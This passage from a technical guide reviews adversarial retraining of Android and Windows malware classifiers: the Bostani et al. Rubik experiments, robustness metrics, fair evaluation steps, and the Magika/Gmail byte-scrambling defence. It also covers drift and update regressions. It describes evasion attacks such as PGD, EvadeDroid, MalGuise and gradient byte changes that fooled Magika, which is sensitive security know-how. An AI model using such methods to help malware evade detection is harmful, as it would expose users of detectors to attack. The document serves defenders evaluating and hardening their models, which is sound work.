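The adversarial samples came from four attacks. Two of them, PGD and JSMA, alter vectors without ensuring that a working app could have them. PGD tends to produce samples that the model confidently misclassifies, while JSMA's samples are less extreme. The other two, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, make only changes that are possible in real apps. PK-Greedy, Pierazzi and colleagues' code-transplanting attack, uses full knowledge of the model, while EvadeDroid uses only the model's decisions.

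Bostani and colleagues trained with all four attacks but tested with only the two realistic ones, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. These normally take more than 200 seconds per sample. For training, the researchers calculated in advance how each permitted change to an app affects its vector, then altered the vectors directly, which took about one second per sample. Training a neural network with PK-Greedy still took around 15 hours per epoch. The other two attacks, PGD and JSMA, took less than a tenth of a second per sample.

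**Relative robustness.** Robust accuracy is 100% minus the attack success rate. To compare models that start from different levels, Bostani and colleagues use relative robustness:

R_rel = (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v) × 100

Here R_v is the ordinary model's robust accuracy and R_h is the hardened model's, both in percent and under the same attack. If hardening raises robust accuracy from 40% to 70%, it gains 30 of the 60 points available, so R_rel is 50%. A rise from 80% to 90% also gives 50%, and a fall from 80% to 70% gives −50%.

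The formula makes the effect of training comparable, but it doesn't measure how safe a model is. In the two examples with an R_rel of 50%, the attack still succeeds on 30% of the malware in one and 10% in the other. R_rel also means little without a measure of clean performance, because a classifier that flags every file would have an R_rel of 100%.

Bostani and colleagues measure clean performance with the F1 score, which falls when the model misses malware or raises false alarms. The table gives F1 scores on DREBIN20 for ordinary training and for training on three kinds of adversarial sample. Each budget is a number of changed features.

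| Features and classifier | Budget | Ordinary | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, neural network | 50 | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| DREBIN, linear SVM | 100 | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| DREBIN, decision tree | 70 | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| RAMDA, neural network | 90 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| RAMDA, linear SVM | 25 | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
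| RAMDA, decision tree | 75 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

The neural networks lost little performance under any kind of training. The linear SVM lost 13.5 points on DREBIN and nearly 20 on RAMDA when trained with PGD, but hardly any with PK-Greedy. Bostani and colleagues suggest that unrealistic samples move the decision boundary into regions that contain no real apps, which makes the classifier worse on ordinary apps.

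The study doesn't report missed malware and false alarms separately. If the SVM on DREBIN caught 90% of the malware both before and after hardening, the drop from 86.1% to 72.6% would mean that its false positive rate rose from about 2% to 6%.

In their main experiments, Bostani and colleagues used half of the malware for adversarial training and varied the budget from 5 to 100 changes. Larger budgets did not steadily improve the relative robustness of the neural networks or decision trees. However, they gave the test attack the same budget as the training attack, so each increase also made the test harder. In a separate experiment on DREBIN, they kept the test attacks fixed and raised the training budget from 100 to 800. This helped little and sometimes made the models worse.

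Increasing the share of adversarial samples from 10% to 100% of the malware had a more consistent effect. It often made the neural networks more robust with little loss in F1. The linear SVM on DREBIN also became more robust, exceeding 60% relative robustness with PGD samples, but its F1 score fell sharply.

More extreme samples were not reliably better. Bostani and colleagues compared 240 evaluations of JSMA-trained models with the PGD equivalents, and the JSMA-trained model was more robust in exactly half. JSMA often worked better for neural networks, while PGD protected linear SVMs on DREBIN more but also lowered their F1 more.

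**Protection against other attacks.** A neural network that used DREBIN features and was trained on PK-Greedy samples had a robust accuracy of 63.6% against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA's unrealistic samples gave 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. The researchers label these figures as robust accuracy gained from training, so the figures may be improvements over the ordinary network rather than final detection rates. Either way, training on PK-Greedy samples gave almost no protection against EvadeDroid.

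Training on realistic samples gave wider protection with RAMDA features than with DREBIN features. On RAMDA, neural networks and decision trees trained on EvadeDroid samples became robust to both attacks. A linear SVM trained the same way reached 31.7% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy on RAMDA, compared with 0.5% on DREBIN.

Bostani and colleagues attribute RAMDA's advantage to its small, dense feature space, which training samples can cover more thoroughly. The 50-change budget may also contribute, since it amounts to 13% of RAMDA's features but only 0.5% of the DREBIN features they used. But without any hardening, the neural network's F1 score was six points lower on RAMDA than on DREBIN, and the SVM's was about 15 points lower.

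To see why protection against one attack carries over to another, the researchers counted how often each feature changed during training and during the test attacks. When training on one attack protected a neural network against another, the two attacks had often changed the same features. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared text, botnets and malware.

The smoothness of the decision boundary predicted robust accuracy poorly. On RAMDA with PGD training, the decision tree's robust accuracy against PK-Greedy fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the budget rose from 50 to 55, then recovered to 49.2% at 60, although the measured roughness of its boundary hardly changed.

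From these results, Bostani and colleagues draw four conclusions:

1. The type of classifier largely determines whether adversarial training costs clean performance.
2. The share of adversarial samples governs the balance between robustness and clean performance.
3. Small, dense feature sets make the training more effective if the classifier and the attack suit them.
4. Robustness depends on training with changes to the features that attackers will use, more than on a smooth boundary.

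### Four evaluation errors

Bostani and colleagues also warn against four common assumptions in tests of hardened models.

1. *Robust accuracy is enough.* A hardened model may look strong only because its ordinary version was already hard to evade. Relative robustness corrects for this.
2. *An attacker with full knowledge is the worst case.* EvadeDroid usually beat PK-Greedy against neural networks trained on PGD samples, although it knows much less about the model. The changes an attack can make to an app also affect its success, so a defender should test with both kinds.
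3. *Repeating an experiment makes the result reliable.* Repetition reduces random variation, but Bostani and colleagues consider it impractical for large studies and recommend fixing the random seeds instead.
4. *A sample that still works is realistic.* Preprocessing may remove the attacker's additions before the classifier receives the file.

Fixing seeds, as advised, lets other researchers reproduce a result, but it doesn't show whether the result depended on the seed. The decision tree's sudden drop at a budget of 55, for example, could be partly chance. Once a defender has narrowed the choice to two or three models, it is practical to train each one several times with different seeds.

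### What to tune first

The classifier and features made a large difference in the Rubik experiments, but a vendor can rarely replace either just to improve retraining. A defender who can choose has reason to prefer a deep neural network. For a linear model, Bostani and colleagues recommend small budgets or less extreme samples, and advise against making all the malware adversarial.

Once the model is chosen, the share of adversarial samples is a good setting to tune first, because its effect was more consistent than the budget's and a defender can test several shares with one batch of samples. Bostani and colleagues recommend starting with a low share and raising it gradually while monitoring both robustness and clean performance. For a vendor, the useful measure of clean performance is the TPR at its own FPR, with the threshold reset for each model.

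The mix of attacks is probably the next thing to adjust. A network that resists PK-Greedy but not EvadeDroid needs different samples, and adding more PK-Greedy samples or using a larger budget may not help. The defender can then raise the budget if attacks slightly above it succeed much more often, and stop raising it if detection of ordinary malware begins to fall.

### From Android to Windows

Bostani and colleagues leave Windows to future work, and some of their findings may not apply to it. A budget of 50 changes is clear when features are yes-or-no, but many of the EMBER features for Windows are counts and statistics. Appending one block of data can shift many of them at once, so the budgets from the Rubik experiments have no direct equivalent for Windows.

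The classifiers also differ. EMBER's models are tree ensembles, whereas the decision tree in the Rubik experiments is a single tree, five levels deep and smoothed so that it can learn from gradients. Its results are weak evidence of how a large ensemble would respond.

The finding that neural networks lose little clean performance also needs checking on Windows, because MalConv, a neural network, lost most of its TPR when trained on Kreuk samples of all three sizes. The measures differ too, and an F1 score can stay almost the same while detection at an FPR of 0.1% gets much worse.

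In both cases, retraining seems to protect against only a narrow range of attacks. Lucas and colleagues' IPR-trained model remained almost as vulnerable to the Kreuk attack as the original model, and the PK-Greedy-trained network likewise remained vulnerable to EvadeDroid.

Some evidence from Windows supports using fewer features. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), attacks got every malicious file past a nearest-neighbour classifier that used EMBER features, but the classifier's robustness was 93.5% with a manually designed set. The researchers note that EMBER's many features help detection but also give attackers more to exploit. This result measures the classifier's robustness before any adversarial training, so it does not show that adversarial training works better on small feature sets.

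Windows classifiers can also be sensitive to the other samples in the training data. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) tested tree-based models with EMBER features. Models trained without ERMDS, a dataset of obfuscated programs, did much worse on it. Adding ERMDS to the training data made the models worse on SOREL-20M, another Windows dataset. Adversarial samples could have a similar effect, and a test set from the same source as the training data might not reveal it. A defender can check for this by testing each retrained model on ordinary files from a second source.

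## Measuring whether the retrained model is more robust

After retraining, the defender has an old model and a new one, and needs to know whether the new one is harder to evade and still catches ordinary malware. A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. Choose each model's threshold on benign files from outside the training data, so that both models have the same FPR.
2. Measure each model's clean TPR, the share of unaltered malware that it detects at that threshold.
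3. Attack the new model afresh. The search starts from original malicious files and targets the new model itself, with the same perturbation budget and number of queries as the search against the old model.
4. Compare the attack success rates on malware that both models detect before the attack.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with an attack that supplied no training samples.
6. Retrain the old model separately on randomly changed malware, and put this control model through the same steps.

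Comparing the original and retrained models at the same FPR requires many benign files. At an FPR of 0.1%, 10,000 benign files produce about 10 false alarms, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true FPR from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 files, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%. If one model's true FPR is higher than the other's, its threshold is too low, and it will seem harder to evade because an attack has to push the score further down.

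Fresh attacks take the most time. Attacking 100 files with the full-strength IPR attack that Lucas and colleagues used would take about five days on one machine, and the defender would have to repeat this for every model. In their follow-up, Lucas and colleagues note that adversarial samples make evaluation computationally demanding, as well as training. Using fewer files saves time but makes the result less precise. With 100 files, a measured attack success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 1,000 files.

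### Detection under attack

The attack success rate can fall even when the new model catches less malware. Suppose a defender tests two models on the same 1,000 malicious files, with both thresholds set to a false positive rate of 0.1%. The old model detects every file the new one detects, and 250 more.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 950 | 700 |
| Of these, evade detection after a fresh attack | 380 | 175 |
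| Attack success rate | 40% | 25% |
| Still detected after the attack | 570 | 525 |
| Attack success rate on the 700 files that both detect | 26% | 25% |

The new model has a much lower attack success rate, but it catches fewer files both before and after the attack. The number that matters here is detection under attack:

detection under attack = clean TPR × (1 − attack success rate)

This gives 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% for the old model and 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% for the new one.

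The last row of the table explains the apparent improvement. Of the 250 files that only the old model detects, 200 evade it after the attack. These 200 count as successful attacks on the old model but are left out of the new model's rate, because the new model misses them even before the attack. On the 700 files that both models detect, retraining made almost no difference.

The formula works only if the attack success rate is measured solely on malware that the model detected before the attack. Some researchers, including Al-Dujaili and colleagues, count every malicious file that evades the model, including those it already missed before the attack. Detection under attack is then 1 minus the reported rate, and multiplying by the clean TPR would count the already missed files twice.

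*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* reports a trade-off like the one in the table, in a Windows detector hardened against MalGuise, an attack that alters program files. Training on altered versions of recent malware reduced the attack's success rate from 13% to 5.1%. Altering the older malware in the training data as well reduced it to 3.2%, but lowered detection of malware by 32–44%. By the formula, the version with the 3.2% rate would catch at least 30% less malware under attack than the version with the 5.1% rate.

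Detection under attack also assumes that attackers have altered every malicious file to fool this particular model. If they have altered only a share *a* of the malware, overall detection is

clean TPR × (1 − *a* × attack success rate).

Suppose a better retrained model has a clean TPR of 90% and an attack success rate of 10%. Under attack it detects 81% of the malware, compared with the old model's 57%. But it detects more malware overall only if *a* exceeds about 17%. Below that, its five-point loss on ordinary malware outweighs its gain on altered files. Defenders can't easily measure *a*, because successful adversarial samples go undetected, so it makes sense to report clean TPR and detection under attack separately.

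### Why replaying old samples overstates the gain

The quickest way to test a retrained model is to rerun the samples that evaded the old one and count how many still evade detection. But these samples exploit the old model's exact parameters, which any retraining changes, so fewer may evade the new model even if it is no more robust.

Replaying old adversarial samples against a retrained model can make it look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) altered files to fool one version of Magika, Google's file-type classifier. They then tested the files on a second model with the same design but a different random seed and order of training data. With 10 bytes changed, the files fooled the second model 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack. Neither model had adversarial training.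 A defender who replayed the old samples on the second model would have seen the success rate fall by 55 percentage points, even though a new search would probably have evaded it as easily as the first.

Replay can underestimate the success of even attackers who have no access to the new model. Nasr and colleagues trained several substitute models and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. As they added substitutes, the success rate on the unseen model approached that of a direct attack.

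Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, found a similar effect between detectors with different designs. They altered programs to evade MalConv and tested them on two other detectors, a random forest with EMBER features and a detector based on ssdeep, a hash that changes little when a file changes little. Few evaded these detectors, and few programs altered to evade these detectors evaded MalConv. The Magika result is more direct evidence about replay, because a retrained model is more like its predecessor than these detectors are like one another.

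A common compromise is to hold back some of the generated samples from training and test the new model on them. This shows that the model has not just memorised its training samples, but the test samples still target the old model. They may also carry the same traces of the generator as the training samples. Salman and colleagues trained a classifier to tell original programs from altered ones, and conclude that extensive changes can make the alteration technique recognisable. A retrained model could flag altered malware because it recognises the technique, and an attacker could then avoid detection by switching to another.

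The defender can check for this by making the same kinds of change to benign files. Salman and colleagues define a false positive rate for this case, the share of altered benign files that the detector flags. If it is much higher than the ordinary false positive rate, the model is probably responding to the alteration. That could cause false alarms in practice, since some legitimate developers also pack or otherwise protect their programs.

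### A second attack and a random control

Running the training attack again on the retrained model can still miss weaknesses that another attack would find. In the Rubik experiments, for example, training on PK-Greedy samples gave a network almost no protection against EvadeDroid. When the drift-adaptive detector was hardened, robustness to MalGuise did not carry over to PGD, which changes feature vectors, or vice versa.

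The second attack can make different changes from the training attack, to test whether the protection is too narrow. It can also run a stronger search over the same changes, to test whether the training attack was too weak. Testing with σ-binary showed that rFGSM was too weak for the network trained with it.

With several attacks, the defender can count a file as evasive if any of them succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30% of the files. An attacker who tries both gets 30% of the files through if the attacks succeed on the same files, and 60% if they succeed on entirely different files. The average success rate is 30% in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

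A control model shows whether the search was worth running. To train it, the defender starts with the same malicious programs and the same permitted changes, but picks the changes at random, without using the classifier's output. The control and the adversarially retrained model get the same number of altered samples. Suppose a fresh attack succeeds 40% of the time against the old model, 34% against the control and 22% against the retrained model. Training on randomly altered malware then accounts for 6 points of the 18-point drop, and the search accounts for the other 12. If the attack had also succeeded 22% of the time against the control, the defender could have skipped the search.

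Lucas and colleagues ran this comparison with fresh attacks and found that training on random changes protected their models far less than training on guided changes. If the defender also trains each model with several seeds, every extra model needs its own fresh attacks.

### How three published tests compare

Published tests of retraining often omit several of these steps. *FCGHunter* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025) retrained Android detectors on samples from a genetic search. *Leveraging the Dark Side* (CrowdStrike, 2023) described how adversarial samples affected the security company's own classifiers. *Magika* also tested adversarial training. The table compares these tests with the procedure.

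| Step | Song and colleagues | CrowdStrike | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same FPR | No | Yes, but no value given | Not applicable |
| Clean performance | Not reported | Unclear | Yes, as accuracy |
| Fresh attack on the new model | No | No | Partly |
| Malware that both models detect | No | No | Same files for all models, but not only those that all classify correctly |
| Attack not used in training | No | No | No |
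| Control with random changes | No | No | No, but a comparison with a new seed |

### FCGHunter's retraining test

FCGHunter attacks Android detectors that use an app's function call graph. Each node is a function, and each edge is a call from one function to another. The detectors convert this graph into a feature vector in different ways. MalScan measures how central each of 21,986 sensitive system functions is in the graph. MaMaDroid groups functions into families and calculates how likely each family is to call each family, including itself. With 11 families, this gives 11 × 11 = 121 features.

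FCGHunter's genetic search evolves sequences of changes to the graph. Some changes depend on earlier ones. For example, the search can't add a call between two functions if an earlier change removed one of them. FCGHunter therefore groups dependent changes and moves each group as a unit during crossover and mutation. Its fitness function uses the model's output and, for some classifiers, an estimate of how much each feature contributes to the verdict. Song and colleagues tested FCGHunter on 40 models, which combined eight feature sets with five types of classifier, and its average success rate was 87.9%.

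A supplementary experiment added between 10 and 90 adversarial samples to the training set and tested the retrained models on 60 others from the same generator. Attack success fell sharply for every feature set, and most of the fall came with the first 10 samples.

The researchers tested every retrained model on the same 60 samples instead of attacking each one afresh, so retraining may be less efficient than it seems. A nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the types they attacked, shows how 10 samples could have such a large effect. It labels a file according to the most similar files in its training data. If FCGHunter's samples tend to resemble one another, adding 10 of them labelled malicious would be enough to catch many of the other 60. In a fresh attack, samples like these would no longer evade detection, and FCGHunter would search for different ones.

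Adding more samples did not help all the models equally. Attack success rates were higher or more erratic for models with MaMaDroid features and more stable for those with MalScan features. Song and colleagues suggest that MaMaDroid's 121 features make the model prone to overfitting and to forgetting patterns it had learned correctly. In the Rubik experiments, by contrast, small, dense feature sets tended to make adversarial training more effective.

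Chance may also explain some of the erratic results. With 60 test samples, each one changes the attack success rate by 1.7 percentage points, and a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 20%. Repeating the retraining with different samples and seeds would show whether the difference between feature sets is real.

Song and colleagues report only attack success for the retrained models, so how well those models detect malware under attack is unknown. Their experiment shows that retraining on a few samples can make a classifier detect more output from the same generator. Košťál and Jureček's retraining experiment on Windows malware supports much the same conclusion.

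### CrowdStrike's figures

CrowdStrike generates training samples with its Adversarial Pipeline, a set of generators for different file formats. The company says the pipeline can quickly produce millions of unique samples, which are runnable programs and not just altered feature vectors.

As CrowdStrike added more adversarial samples to the training data, the TPR rose from 80% to 90% at a fixed FPR, halving the share of missed malware. The company reports improvement across a wide range of FPRs, so a lucky choice of threshold is unlikely to explain the result.

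Fixing the FPR is a strength of this test, but it isn't clear what the test files were. CrowdStrike describes them only as a subset of data selected to closely mirror real-world samples. If they were unaltered, the rise from 80% to 90% is a gain in clean TPR and does not show that evasion became harder. If they came from the company's generators, the test nearly repeats the attacks used in retraining. The article also omits the FPR, and a TPR of 90% is much more impressive at an FPR of 0.01% than at 1%.

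The article's other figure is a 19% increase in the "retention of malware samples at high confidence levels". Retention presumably means that the model still confidently flags a malicious file after it has been altered, but CrowdStrike doesn't define the term or give the starting level. If retention started at 50%, a 19% increase could bring it to 59.5% (a relative increase) or 69% (an increase in percentage points). CrowdStrike gives no sample counts for either figure, and no outside researchers appear to have checked them.

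An earlier experiment at CrowdStrike came closer to the full procedure, although it did not involve the company's products. In 2019, data scientist David Elkind trained neural networks on EMBER features. He paired each training file with a copy that had random text appended, and penalised the network when its internal representations of the two files differed. He then took malware that the networks detected and repeatedly added random text to try to evade detection. The networks trained with the penalty detected significantly more of the modified files than an ordinary network did.

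This is a fresh attack, since Elkind modified the files for the test and kept trying. But the search was blind, and it used the same kind of change as the training. He also tried other changes, but the software that computes EMBER features rejected the resulting files, so whether retraining protects against those changes is untested. He cautions that the results have no bearing on the company's own models, which use different data and features.

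### Magika and the defence that Gmail adopted

Gmail detects malware in three stages. First, a fast scan looks for obvious signs of known malware. Magika and some older tools then identify the file's type. Finally, the system sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, because running the most advanced scanners on every file would be too slow. Magika does not detect malware itself, so an attack on it succeeds if Magika misidentifies the file's type, which can send the file to an unsuitable scanner.

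The version of Magika that Nasr and colleagues attacked uses 1,536 bytes of each file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and chooses among 113 file types. Google had published the model with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could test it with white-box access. The researchers used the gradient to choose which bytes to change. On 1,130 test files, 10 of each type, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time.

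Those changes could damage the files. When the researchers changed only bytes that don't affect the format of seven common file types, they needed to change 13 bytes to reach 90%. With the Gmail team's permission, they also sent one altered malicious PDF through the whole system to their own account, and Gmail delivered it.

The researchers adversarially trained the private versions of Magika on new samples at every training step, but they generated these samples against the public model rather than the private one. In this respect the method resembles adversarial retraining, where the samples also target an earlier model.

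A larger training budget protected the model against larger changes, but once an attack exceeded that budget, its success rate rose to nearly 100%. Testing at a single small budget would not have shown this. Training with a 10-byte budget also lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%, which triples the number of files that Magika misidentifies.

Two details limit what the experiment shows about retraining. The study's defence tests assume an attacker who can't access the private model, so they don't fully meet the requirement of a fresh attack. A direct attack would probably do at least as well. The 35% success rate for models that differed only in their seed also can't serve as a baseline here, because success rates near 100% suggest that this experiment's attacks were stronger than carrying samples over from one model.

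Nasr and colleagues also tried hiding which bytes the private model uses, but attackers who trained enough substitute models still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The defence Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes before they reach the model. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each 16-byte block with a secret key, and the model trains on the scrambled bytes. Identical blocks always produce the same output, so patterns that identify a file type can survive. An attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input.

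To test this defence, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Attacks that changed 50 bytes fooled the protected model only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. One round had little effect on accuracy, but further rounds reduced it considerably.

A real attacker could usually change far more than 50 bytes. According to Nasr and colleagues, most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 changed bytes within the first 2,048. They acknowledge that the number of changed bytes doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort, and they found that even random changes can fool the protected model if there are enough of them. They measured how often the model misidentified files but not how much malware Gmail missed as a result, so the effect on malware detection is unknown.

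The protection also depends on secrecy. An attacker who has the key and the private model's parameters could still evade the deployed system, and so could one who can send it enough queries.

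## Repeating the cycle as malware and attacks change

A comparison between an old and a retrained model is valid only at the time of the test. After release, malware and benign software keep changing, attackers look for other ways to alter their files, and the defender's next update changes the model again. Any of these changes can undo the gains from retraining.

Drift alone can greatly reduce a classifier's performance. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained seven kinds of Android classifier and tested them on later apps. Their average F1 score was 80.4% in the first month after training but only about 27% over three years. On Windows, new malware families appear quickly. In the 2024 malware collection used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, 27% to 50% of the families in a given month were absent the month before. Adversarial samples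 made from older malware may not represent these new families.

*MADAR* (2025) describes how a classifier updated every month with only the latest samples gradually forgets older malware families and starts to flag benign files that it used to pass. Attackers can then bring back old malware, perhaps with slight modifications, in what *MADAR* calls a retrograde malware attack. As a remedy, the paper proposes replay, which mixes a selection of older samples into each update.

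### Detections lost in an update

An updated model can miss malware that the old one caught, even if it catches more overall. Suppose the old model catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and the new one catches 920, which raises the TPR by two points. If the new model catches 50 files that the old one missed, it also misses 30 that the old one caught, and customers lose their protection against those 30.

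A sample that goes from a correct to an incorrect verdict is a negative flip. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) applies this idea to malware and calls the problem security regression. For a dataset of N samples, the negative flip rate is

NFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[ f_old(x) = y and f_new(x) ≠ y ],

where f_old and f_new are the two models' verdicts, y is the correct label, and the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In the example, the rate is 30/1,000 = 3%. A defender can calculate it separately for malware, where flips are lost detections, and for benign files, where they are new false alarms.

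Adversarial retraining is itself an update, so it can cause negative flips too. *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* points out that an update meant to improve robustness can let through attacks that used to fail. If an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 files against the old model and on 25 against the new one, the lower success rate does not show that those 25 may include a few files on which the attack failed before.

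*Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (2024) examines the problem in Windows detectors hardened against altered programs. After retraining, the detectors missed some malware they had previously caught and raised new false alarms, and the losses were worse on later data. The counts appear to include altered samples, so they don't show how much unaltered malware the detectors missed.

The alternative proposed there is to leave the existing detector in place and add a second one that looks for adversarial samples. The second detector can only add alerts, so every file the first one flags stays flagged. This means the first detector's false alarms also remain, and the second may add others. Some attacks adapted to the second detector got through.

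A defender who retrains can't realistically demand zero flips. Resetting the threshold moves some files across it, and even a different random seed can change the verdict on borderline files. A more practical approach is to set a limit on flips and inspect the files that the retrained model no longer detects. Thirty missed files from a family that is spreading now are more urgent than 30 from one that disappeared years ago, but retrograde attacks are a reason not to ignore old families entirely.

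### A release cycle

With these risks in mind, a defender can organise each release as follows:

1. **Collect new data.** Gather and label recent malware and benign files. Keep the newest ones out of training so that they can serve as a test, and keep a selection of older samples in the training set.
2. **Review the permitted changes.** Add kinds of alteration that have turned up in real malware or in published attacks since the last release.
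3. **Attack the current model.** Generate adversarial samples from recent malware as well as older malware, check that they still work, and hold some back for testing.
4. **Retrain.** Use the ordinary data together with adversarial samples from this round and earlier ones. Then reset the threshold on recent benign files.
5. **Test the candidate.** Run the comparison from the previous section with the newest malware in the test set. Also count the negative flips on malware that the current model catches, and on adversarial samples held back in earlier rounds.
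6. **Release or reject.** Compare the results with limits set in advance. If the candidate fails, keep the current model in service and find out why.

Suppose the defender releases an update only if the clean TPR does not fall, the attack success rate falls, and the update loses at most 10 detections per 1,000 malicious files. The candidate from the earlier example raises the TPR from 90% to 92% and lowers attack success from 40% to 25%, but it loses 30 detections, so the defender rejects it. The defender finds that 24 of the 30 files belong to one family, whose samples had been dropped from the training data to make room for new ones. After the defender restores those samples and retrains, the next candidate has a TPR of 91.5%, an attack success rate of 26% and eight lost detections, so the defender releases it.

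The second candidate is slightly worse on both headline measures. Without the limit on lost detections, the defender would have released the first one.

If the defender rejects several candidates in a row on the same test files, the one that passes may have done so partly by luck, so it needs a final test on new files.

### Five monthly updates on Windows malware

Li, Akil and Bertino tested hardening together with regular updates in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026). They used AdvDA, a detector that converts a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network originally trained on ordinary pictures.

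AdvDA is designed for defenders who can label only a few new files each month. It combines labelled files from an older period with a small number of recent ones, and training minimises

L_old + 0.5 · L_new + 0.02 · Ω.

The first two terms are the classification losses on the older and recent files. The third, Ω, is large when a second network can distinguish older from recent files by their internal representations in AdvDA. Keeping Ω small pushes AdvDA to represent older and recent files similarly, so that what it learned from the many older labels also applies to recent files.

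The older malware came from March to May 2024. For each update, the researchers added 500 labelled files from one month, both malicious and benign, and tested the model on malware from the following month. For the first update, they added files from July and tested on malware from August, and for the fifth, they added files from November and tested on malware from December. They did not carry the recent files over from one update to the next.

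They then hardened the updated models against two attacks. PGD, the standard gradient attack, could change every pixel of the image by up to 2 steps (the small budget) or 8 steps (the large budget) on a brightness scale of 255. The resulting images may not correspond to any program. MalGuise alters the program itself in ways meant to preserve its behaviour, and uses only the detector's score.

This produced nine models, one of them without hardening. Six were trained on PGD samples, using three methods at each of two budgets. All three methods altered the recent files. One left the older files unchanged, another altered them to increase the classification loss, and the third altered them to change the model's output as much as possible. The last two models were trained on MalGuise samples, one using samples made only from recent malware and the other using samples made from both recent and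 older malware.

Li and colleagues attacked every model directly, at false positive rates (FPRs) of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, using only malware that all nine models detected. Their PGD attack took 20 steps in the test and 5 in training. The table gives averages over the five updates, and attack success is also averaged over the three FPRs.

| Altered samples used in training | Success of large-budget PGD | Success of MalGuise | Clean TPR | Hours per update |
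|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small PGD, recent files only | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Small PGD, older files altered to raise the loss | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Small PGD, older files altered to shift the output | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| Large PGD, recent files only | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| Large PGD, older files altered to raise the loss | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
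| Large PGD, older files altered to shift the output | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, recent and older malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Small-budget PGD also succeeded every time against the undefended model. Training on matching samples reduced its success rate to 28.6% if the older files stayed unaltered, and to 3.2% or 3.7% if the defender altered them too. When both the attack and the training used the large budget, PGD still succeeded at least 12% of the time, and that training lowered clean TPR by 10 to 13 points.

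A defender who guesses the budget wrongly can lose most of the protection. Large-budget PGD succeeded between 76% and almost 100% of the time against the models trained with the small budget.

Training against one attack did not reliably protect against the other. PGD evaded both MalGuise-trained models every time. MalGuise succeeded against the PGD-trained models 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the undefended model, but these differences are small compared to the variation between months.

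PGD's perfect success rate probably exaggerates the danger, because PGD changes every pixel at once and a real program can't be altered so freely. MalGuise is more realistic, but it was never very effective against this detector. When Li and colleagues ran it on MalConv as a check, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They suggest the difference arises because AdvDA's image network is insensitive to small local changes in a file.

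Training against MalGuise helped little because the attack posed a limited threat to begin with. Detection under attack was roughly 61% for the undefended model, 66% for the model trained on recent MalGuise samples, and only 30% for the model trained on both recent and older samples.

Li and colleagues attribute that last model's 32-to-44-point drop in TPR to replacing the older malware with altered versions that resemble neither ordinary old malware nor new malware. Another, simpler cause may be that the training set contained much less malware than before. MalGuise rarely succeeds against AdvDA, so the amount of malware would have fallen if only successful samples replaced the originals. Keeping the originals and adding the altered samples to them, as most methods in earlier sections do, would avoid both problems.

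An ordinary update took 0.24 hours, and hardening against MalGuise with recent malware raised this to 0.76 hours. Including the older malware raised it to 18.4 hours, nearly all spent generating samples with 30 parallel processes. That would still fit into a monthly schedule, so the loss of detection is a stronger argument than running time against including the older malware.

The test sets were small, with only 54 to 541 malicious files for each combination of month and FPR. In the smallest set, one file changes the attack success rate by 1.9 points. The two MalGuise-trained models differ by 1.9 points on average, which is less than the month-to-month standard deviation of either. The test also included only malware that all nine models detect, so most of the files were easy to detect. Attacks on the excluded malware would probably succeed more often.

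The experiment repeats the update five times, but it doesn't test cumulative hardening. Each month's hardening starts from an undefended AdvDA model and uses no adversarial samples from earlier months. The benign files also have no dates, so Li and colleagues treated benign software as unchanging. A vendor would have to test whether new benign programs cause more false alarms in the hardened model.

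### Fifteen rounds with varied samples

In August 2026, McFadden and colleagues published hardening experiments that did accumulate samples over many rounds. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent that selects changes to Android malware from a fixed list. Each change adds a piece of code from a benign app. As in the Rubik experiments, the researchers worked out each change's effect on the feature vector in advance.

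In each of 15 rounds, one study trained a new agent against the current classifier and added every distinct evasive sample the agent found during training to the classifier's training data. With a constant amount of agent training, the number of new samples dropped sharply after five rounds. Doubling the amount every five rounds kept producing new samples. On this schedule, 15 rounds take 35 units of agent training instead of 15, so a defender should expect later rounds to need more agent training.

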